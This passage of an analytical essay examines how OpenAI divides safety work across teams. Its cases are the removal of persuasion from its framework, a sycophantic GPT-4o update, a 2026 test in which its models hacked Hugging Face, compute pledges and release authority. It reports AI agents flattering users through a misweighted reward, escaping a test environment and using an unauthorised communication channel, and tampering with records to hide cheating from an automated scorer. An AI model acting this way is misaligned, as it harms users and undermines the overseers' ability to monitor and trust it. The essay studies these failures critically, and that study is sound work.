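OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It also said that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Severity seems an unlikely reason for the exclusion, because OpenAI had described persuasion as a weapon against nation-states. The risks seem more likely to fail the last criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can sometimes counter it. If so, that criterion excludes the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative.

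OpenAI changed its view of what the framework was for. Neither version of it contains evidence that models had become less persuasive. OpenAI has a reasonable case for changing its view, since a test of one model can't measure how much damage large amounts of persuasive text would do in an election. The damage depends on social networks, laws and how many people use the model.

It is harder to find out who handles persuasion now. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec, limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence campaigns, but it doesn't name a team. In Kolter's 2026 list of safety groups, the model policy team writes the Model Spec and other teams investigate misuse, so at least two teams probably handle persuasion.

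Parts of the old category also moved to two Research Categories. Deception is now under "Undermining Safeguards", and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) is under "Long-range Autonomy".

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high for persuasion after safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, no degree of persuasiveness can hold up a release by itself. The Model Spec guides how OpenAI trains a model, but investigators can only look for misuse once people are using the model. OpenAI in effect moved persuasion from emerging risks to current harms by changing its criteria, without pointing to any event that had made the danger current.

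### The flattering update to GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. Nine days later, on 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

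OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about a day. The update was available only briefly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model on several reward signals, which score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

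An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes the model more flattering, although nobody decided that it should be.

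### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

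None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests more to follow progress than to stop a release.

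The checks thus worked best against misuse, but an ordinary person could ask for advice in good faith and get a dangerous answer. Like the privacy leak, this kind of harm had no obvious place in Madry's 2023 account of who does what to whom.

### A product defect and a misaligned model

OpenAI withdrew the update, which was a faulty product to customers and a simple case of misalignment to alignment researchers. OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful and used people's approval as one measure of helpfulness, so the model learned to win approval. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that goes against its intent, and the model's sycophancy fits that definition because the Model Spec discouraged it. In its first post on the problem, OpenAI described steps to "realign the model's behavior".

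OpenAI had expected human feedback to fail for superintelligence because people wouldn't be able to judge its work. In this case, a badly weighted reward in a popular product was enough to cause the failure. Users could understand the answers, and some apparently preferred the agreeable ones.

The problem did not clearly belong to any team in the 2023 division. Safety Systems was responsible for deployed models, but a separate group, Model Behavior, shaped how ChatGPT responded to users. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, which worked on misalignment, almost a year earlier. It had also just removed persuasion from Preparedness's remit, although that team's tests might not have helped, because a model can be bad at changing people's minds and still agree with them far too readily.

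### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman after their 16-year-old son took his own life, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to do it. Ortutay reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025) that seven more lawsuits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

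These suits concern GPT-4o in general, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, so restoring the version from before the April update did not resolve the complaint. A court has yet to judge the allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families had taken their case to a San Francisco courtroom.

Eight state attorneys general later sued OpenAI as well, filing on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Another complaint is that OpenAI broke a pledge to direct more computing power to safety research.

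The same kinds of lawsuit cover chatbots that harm their users and AI agents that commit computer crimes. A court can decide whether a product was defective, or whether a company misled its customers, without deciding whether the harm counts as current, emerging or future.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. No one had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

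The incident belongs to all three categories. The test measured an emerging risk. OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour largely to misalignment, which its Superalignment team once studied with far more capable future systems in mind. The behaviour was also already harming a real company.

Experts differed somewhat on how serious the misalignment was. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University said the models had kept to the goal they were given but pursued it in an unexpected way, and he saw no sign of scheming (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). A month later, METR and Redwood Research reported that the AI agents had tried to hide their cheating from the test's automated scorer, partly by tampering with records of what they had done. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

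### Who knew what

The table shows what people at OpenAI knew, according to the company's technical report on the incident and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
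| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a security test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage; the leaders responsible were unaware of the agents' channel |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The main break-in took place without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
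| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |

The June alert weakens the case for blaming this on the division of safety work, even though one team had information that another needed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had traced the suspicious activity to the agents' channel by the time of that alert, yet the leaders of the July response still didn't know the channel existed. The warning seems not to have passed from the people who answer alerts to the people in charge of them, which could happen however the work is divided.

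OpenAI has not named the team that saw the signs in May, so outsiders can't tell whether the information had to pass from alignment to security, from research to safety, or up the management chain. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, so the account of May and June comes only from OpenAI, although it embarrasses the company.

The division may have mattered more for the safeguards. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these security tests. It also ran the tests without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test.

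Removing some protections made sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which wouldn't have changed the test result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of danger, warning in the cybersecurity part of its 2025 framework that a capable model able to act on its own for long periods might get around test environments and monitoring. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such models. The framework thus already connected cybersecurity with misalignment, but the people handling the alerts in June and July did not act on that connection.

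### Handing over a risk

The cases went wrong in different ways. With persuasion, OpenAI planned the transfer and explained it publicly, but didn't name a new owner. With flattery, researchers were studying part of the problem, but the company never passed their work to the people who decided on launches. The Hugging Face warning had to reach, within weeks, someone with the authority to stop a test.

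OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the behaviour of AI agents may "not always fit neatly" into the usual types of safety or security incident, and that a response can require alignment, safety, security and post-training staff. It plans to specify which teams must take part. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

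After the flattering update, OpenAI similarly promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements of them. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. Both reforms attach a duty to a decision, such as releasing a model or stopping a test. This is probably more useful than a better list of categories, because the person making the decision has to deal with the problem whichever team it belongs to.

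Sorting risks by cause would have helped with some of this. In OpenAI's newer classification, the flattery and the Hugging Face break-in both count as misalignment, and they had similar causes. Users' ratings rewarded flattery, and OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards during training for getting around the limits of their environment. A team that checked what training rewarded might have caught both problems. But the break-in would still have needed a security team, and most dangers from persuasion would have gone to the people working on misuse.

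### Risks that stayed put

Other risks have moved much less. OpenAI has tracked biological and chemical weapons in both versions of its framework, and its main concern has stayed much the same. In its 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI gave the work a separate leader but did not change its subject or divide it among unrelated teams. This may be partly because the danger is still mainly something to prevent, and a team doesn't have to hand over an emerging risk until it becomes a current harm.

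Some current harms also seem easy to assign. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI contrasted its weak checks on personality with its extensive tests for privacy and forbidden content. It also already had tests for malicious use that could block a launch. A harm such as a privacy leak can be hard to classify but easy to assign if the company has dealt with it before and knows how to test for it.

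Cybersecurity is a less reassuring example, because a company can keep a risk in the right category for years and still be surprised by who causes the harm. Cybersecurity has stayed in the framework under the same name since 2023, yet a test of that risk led to the Hugging Face incident.

Persuasion, flattery and the Hugging Face incident can't show how often assignment fails. They attract attention because something changed or went wrong, while a smooth handover is rarely reported. Three failures would be a tenth of the total if OpenAI deals with 30 kinds of risk, but only a hundredth if it deals with 300. All three cases also come from one company, which has published unusually detailed accounts of two of them. Other developers may have had similar trouble and not disclosed it.

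A proper estimate would need a record of every serious incident, including those a company handled well. For each one, the company would need to record which team first saw the problem, which team was responsible for it, and how long it took for a leader who could act to hear about it. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders of the July response still hadn't heard about the problem after more than five weeks.

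## Do separate teams get the resources and authority they need?

A team needs staff and computing power to study a danger, and a warning that reaches the right leader helps only if that leader acts on it. OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether teams get both resources and authority, because it publicly promised computing power for Superalignment's work and published the procedure by which its Preparedness team's findings could stop a model.

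### The promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to use a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years on the problem of controlling superintelligence. The promise covered only the compute, or computing power (for AI, mostly time on specialised chips), that OpenAI had secured by that July, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

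OpenAI's promise didn't include a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the 20% in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). In its first year, the Superalignment team would have had 2,000 of them on the most generous reading, 500 if they were spread evenly, and 100 or 200 on the slowest schedule. If OpenAI had tripled its stock in the meantime, 500 chips would have been less than 2% of the total. The schedule mattered more than the headline figure because the team lasted only about ten months.

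### Refused requests

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" capacity. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among the executives who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

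OODA Loop reposted a separate report in which someone from the team said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. All of these sources were anonymous, but their accounts fit what Jan Leike said publicly when he resigned.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then, after Altman's return, stopped working at OpenAI. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over chips. If so, the team's access to compute depended on his standing in the company, even though it was a separate team with a public promise behind it.

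Chips were scarce and OpenAI presumably refused other teams too, so a refusal alone isn't a sign of neglect. Superalignment's case was different because the company had promised it a specific share. The team seems to have been less short of people than of chips. It had about 25 members when it closed, somewhat more than the 15 to 20 typical of OpenAI's safety teams in late 2023.

*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives a more precise figure for the team's share: 1–2% of compute. The figure is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later. If the figure is right, OpenAI could argue that it was following the slowest schedule, with most of the compute still to come, but it closed the team in the first year.

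### OpenAI's answer

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They asked what steps the company was taking to do so or, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman restated the pledge the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" and had said so the previous July.

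But the July announcement was about superintelligence, and Altman's version covers much more. Research on biased answers would count as safety-related research, and software that monitors for abuse would count as a safety effort. Such software can use a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring AI agents adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the agents it monitors. That extra computing power would count toward the pledge as Altman worded it, even if none of it were used for research on superintelligence.

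Altman was vaguer still in 2026. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that OpenAI would continue to "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company that counted safety-adjacent projects could probably reach 20% quite easily.

The missing figures may still come out in court. The eight states' lawsuit includes a complaint about a broken computing pledge, and the quarterly budgets would be obvious evidence.

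### What the team produced

Superalignment's best-known research is its December 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Other researchers have improved on the method since the team disbanded.

One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, because a team can study GPT-2 and GPT-4 with little compute, but it can't build and run the automated researcher that Superalignment planned. Still, ten months is too short to judge a four-year programme, and more compute might not have produced better results.

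The clearest example of OpenAI prioritizing safety research came after it merged safety and research in 2026. When the company moved its research into more secure computing environments that August, it wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first, while a significant amount of other work stayed paused. A safety team inside research may therefore get higher priority than Superalignment did, at least in the weeks after a serious incident.

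### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's Preparedness team needed authority more than chips, because its findings only mattered if somebody acted on them. The table compares the decision procedures in the 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The 2023 wording comes from thezvi's quotations, and the 2025 wording comes from OpenAI's own text.

| Step | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
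| Measure | Preparedness runs the tests and writes reports | Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards |
| Recommend | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and sends them to leadership and the board at the same time | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and advises leadership |
| Decide | Leadership | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
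| Overrule | The board may reverse the decision | The board may reverse the decision or order a different course |

In both versions, the people who measure the danger can't block decisions. OpenAI made this more explicit in 2025, when it added that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't have the ability to "filibuster". The leaders who decide whether to launch a model also appoint the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, and provide the resources for safeguards.

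The board's access to reports also changed. In 2023, the board was supposed to receive every report when leadership did. Under the 2025 version, its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but directors need to know there is something to ask about before they ask for one.

thezvi's objection that no one below leadership has a veto applies to both versions. thezvi also pointed out a symmetry in the procedure. Leadership can reject advice to stop as easily as advice to proceed, although a wrong decision to proceed could do far more damage. In theory the board's right to overrule makes it the real decision-maker, but only if it is fully informed and its members feel able to use that right.

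One argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible. Another is that with four vetoes, any one group could block a release for a bad reason. thezvi's answer to the second argument is that ordinary disagreements wouldn't have to lead to a veto. A veto would also record a group's refusal, which would help outsiders find out who had wanted to stop.

### The rules for release and training

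The 2025 framework also changed the requirements for each level of danger. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings because they had not affected its decisions. Before releasing a model rated high, OpenAI must now have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet determined which safeguards would be sufficient at the critical level, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

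It is unclear how strict this promise is. Read literally, it requires a halt only until OpenAI has written a standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. The company can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

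thezvi had a more basic complaint about the 2023 rules, which let OpenAI continue training a model with critical abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to high. A company that waits for a model to reach the critical level has already built a model that may be able to escape or break into almost anything. thezvi wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training might plausibly take a model that far.

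### Whether OpenAI had already crossed the line

In July 2026 several outside experts argued that this had happened. The models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated high for cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased system. Under the framework, a model is critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
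- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three people from AI policy and watchdog groups. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project also thought it had, on a plain reading of the definition, because the models had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

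The best defence, which Johnson also described, is that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw than those the models used, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was carrying out a review. It later called Astra the first model it had designated critical, which implies that it never gave the unreleased system that rating.

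This was the second such dispute in six months. In February, safety experts said OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a high rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, citing the framework's phrase "in conjunction with."

The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's table of safeguards calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model rated high in cybersecurity. The words "in conjunction with" are in a different column, which describes the danger. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but a rule seems unlikely to restrain a company that both writes and interprets it.

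### The slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI applied the critical rule for the first time in August 2026. The table shows the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI pauses research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet |
| End of July | OpenAI breaks up its Preparedness team, according to a report that it denies |
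| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| By 4 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

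The training pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's 7 August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reports that the company had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice. The company then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown.

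OpenAI only partly halted Astra's development, continuing some training on a smaller scale under the new controls. That probably satisfies the literal rule, because OpenAI specified stricter controls as soon as it announced the problem, but most people would take "halt further development" to mean more than this. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update the document before any model reached the critical level. Eleven days after announcing the problem with Astra, it was still promising to do so.

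OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results of the extra work. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

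These are large improvements, though about one trick request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch those. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. About four weeks passed between the first warning and the release (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

OpenAI has not named the person who decided to slow Astra, and its statements use "we". Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had designated. The Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, but it isn't public whether the group asked for the slowdown, or for a longer one.

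### Staff who asked for more caution

Two employees had warned top executives about weak security months before the models escaped, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so OpenAI could release its models on time. Outside researchers had also found several security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

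If this account is right, the people with authority received the warning and rejected it. That failure differs from the one in June and July, when the leaders handling the incident didn't know what their colleagues had seen. A separate safety team might have made the warning harder to ignore, but under either version of the framework, executives could still have gone ahead.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes an essay in which he blamed OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. If Robinson is right, moving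 the safety teams around would not fix the problem, because the company would still learn mainly from failures.

### Anthropic's delay

The closest comparison is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Both companies held back training, but Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, which makes clear who is accountable for it, and he said no incident had prompted it.

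Anthropic has kept separate safety teams, though it doesn't divide them by time horizon, and its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions to develop a model. This is weak evidence that separate teams make a company more willing to stop before something goes wrong. Anthropic hasn't explained which team, if any, asked for the six-week delay, and it was under heavy public criticism at the time. It had also just raised a lot of money, which would make the delay easier to afford.

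### Two ways to read the slowdown

On the favourable reading, OpenAI showed in August 2026 that it could restrain itself without a separate Preparedness team. It found the danger in its own tests, told the public within a day, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web, which criticised the reorganisation, proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. The August slowdown would have passed that test.

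But this reading assumes that the team was gone, which OpenAI denies. If Preparedness still existed, the slowdown can't show what happens without it. Even if OpenAI had disbanded the team, it had done so only days earlier, and presumably still had most of the members and the tests and thresholds they had developed. The effects of losing a team may take a year or more to appear, as people leave and tests become outdated.

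The less favourable reading is that OpenAI slowed down only because it had been publicly embarrassed. The order of events supports this, since OpenAI began pausing work right after the Hugging Face incident and before it had any finding about Astra. The stricter isolation and monitoring it introduced also responded to the kind of weakness its employees had reportedly warned about months earlier.

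One earlier case counts against this reading. According to its August statement, OpenAI set out extra safeguards, testing and security controls under the framework in June 2025, when its models were approaching the high threshold for biology. No comparable incident had forced it to do so. But those precautions did not include a pause in training, so they were a much easier test of the company's willingness to stop.

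Both readings may be partly right. The framework gave OpenAI a rule to apply to Astra, and the incident made it very costly to ignore the rule. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal record, which should exist, because the company promised in 2025 to document the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. It would help to know three things:

- Whether OpenAI had scheduled the August tests of Astra before it discovered the break-in on 19–20 July. If so, the slowdown probably owed more to the procedure.
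- Whether anyone had formally asked for the new security controls before the incident, and who had refused.
- How often leadership has rejected the advisory group's recommendations, and how many of those would have delayed a release.

A high acceptance rate would not be enough to show that a group has influence. If leadership had followed all 20 of its recommendations, the group might be very influential, or it might have learned to ask only for what it could get. Leadership's response is more informative when following the advice would mean missing a launch date.

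Outsiders may get a better test, without seeing any records, if OpenAI finds that a model has reached the critical level in biology or self-improvement when no recent incident is in the news. If OpenAI then slowed down as much as it did in August 2026, the case for a separate team would be weaker. If it instead reinterpreted the threshold and released the model on schedule, the critics would have good reason to say that its earlier restraint had depended on the embarrassment.
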